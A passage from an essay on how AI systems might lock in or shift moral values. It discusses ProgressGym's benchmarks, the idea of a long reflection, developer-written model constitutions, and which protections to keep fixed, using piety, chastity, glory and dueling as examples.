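- **Co-evolve:** the system's own output influences the stand-in people, and its score depends on how close they come to later centuries' values.

The simplest method is to retrain the system on each new century's preferences. A more ambitious one is to project past trends forward and train the system on the projection. For example, if religion's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in one century, a straight-line projection would put it at 0.4 in the next.

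The researchers combined both methods with two common ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a model of what people prefer and then uses that model to train the system. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system on the preferences directly. The table gives the best score for retraining and for the more successful kind of projection. Higher scores are better, but they can't be compared across tasks.

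| Task | RLHF, retraining | RLHF, projection | DPO, retraining | DPO, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.28 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 23.25 | 29.49 | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Co-evolve | 38.65 | failed | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Neither method performs consistently better than the other. In the case marked "failed", training damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory. They also admit that the historical models reflect the values of their centuries only to a limited extent and that the texts have little cultural diversity.

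A deeper difficulty is how *ProgressGym* defines progress. The paper says it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but its second and third tasks reward closeness to later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. In its texts, religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls sharply after the seventeenth. A system that predicted this fall would score well whether or not people were right to become less pious.

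An AI system that only follows people's values would let piety return as soon as people valued it again, but one that extrapolates from piety's long decline would predict further decline. If that second system also influenced its users, it might discourage a revival before they had considered one.

### A long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity should avoid committing itself to any set of values before it has had time to compare them. He and Toby Ord use the term "long reflection" for a period in which people, once safe from extinction and other disasters, work out together what a good future would be. MacAskill treats this as an ideal, and in practice he recommends preserving many cultures and political systems, with free speech and free movement between them, so that people can see which ways of life do well.

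One of his examples of lock-in is Confucianism, which prizes filial piety. Several schools of thought competed in ancient China until the Han emperors began to favor Confucianism in the second century BC. With interruptions, it kept its official position for most of the next two thousand years, and filial piety kept its high standing along with it. Confucianism eventually lost that position, but Finnveden and colleagues think a well-defended AI institution could prevent that kind of loss.

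The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a strong world government could make everyone wait, and that such a government might not want the wait to end. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But someone would still have to decide who takes part and when a conclusion counts.

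A long reflection would in principle let people reconsider every good that lost standing, and Anscombe's case for chastity would get as much time as Goldman's case against it. But some goods are harder to defend by argument than others. If Williams was right that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, a thousand years of it might leave people with only the easily defended ones. MacAskill's advice to keep many ways of life going would help, because people could then learn about piety from monasteries as well as from debates. AI systems would probably also supply many of the arguments, and their secular leanings could influence the result.

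### Documents that developers can rewrite

Some AI companies already publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and revise them. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it several times over the following year and a half. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said it expected to change the document. Both documents contain a few firm prohibitions and much more guidance.

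In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules. In a passage that Tomašev and colleagues quote, it says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions as open while keeping a strong default toward norms that most people share. That default makes it unlikely that a clever argument would persuade Claude to support a return to dueling, but it also favors whatever most people believe now.

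Restoring a demoted good to such a document could take an afternoon, but the company decides whether to do it, and the change takes effect only when the company trains or instructs a model with the new text. Until then, the old text affects everyone who uses the model. Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed constitution to their equations and find that it pulls all users toward the same point. Suppose a devout town would settle at +1 and a secular one at −1, and the constitution is neutral, at 0. If the assistants' models move toward the constitution as fast as toward their users (both at 0.1), and α and w_learn are 0.3 and 0.1 as before, the towns end up at +0.4 and −0.4. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.8 without either town persuading the other.

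Tomašev and colleagues suggest that constitutions could instead contain different principles for different contexts, so that people could steer a model toward their own tradition. The devout town could then have assistants that take its piety seriously. This would protect a demoted good among people who still prize it, but would do little to bring it to anyone else's attention.

Developers could also ask the public what to write. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, researchers trained a model on principles from a public deliberation. It showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a comparison model and did equally well on standard tests. Public deliberation gives religious people a say in proportion to their numbers, so it matters a great deal which public the developer asks. Deliberation would help piety in India and hurt it in Sweden. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic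 Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. According to Tomašev and colleagues, its main finding was that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of different models.

### What to keep fixed

Any procedure that can restore a good value can also admit a bad one. If users, voters or company executives can restore piety to a list, they can also restore laws against blasphemy. The danger is greater for a system that follows public opinion closely, because it would support persecution as well as reform if the public did. A frozen list would at least keep its protections, but it would also keep its mistakes, and a single wrongly included good can do great harm.

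Finnveden and colleagues think some things, such as basic human rights, may be worth making permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. Unlike a fixed good, a fixed protection limits what people may do to others but leaves each person to decide what to live for. Freedom of speech, the right to leave a community and protection from violence also keep revision possible, since people who may not speak or leave have little chance of changing anyone's mind.

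People can be wrong about protections too. Many slaveholders in 1800 would have put their property rights first on a list of permanent protections. One safeguard is to fix only those protections that everyone they bind or affect would accept. In 1800, that would have required asking the slaves. Another safeguard is to keep the fixed list short and make everything else easy to change.

Protections of this kind affect the four goods differently. Chastity and piety could regain their old rank as long as nobody enforced them, though Aquinas, who approved of executing heretics, would have thought this inadequate. Soldiers could still win glory by defending their country, but not by conquest. Dueling for honor is harder to classify, because both men agreed to fight, but many did so only because refusing would have ruined them.
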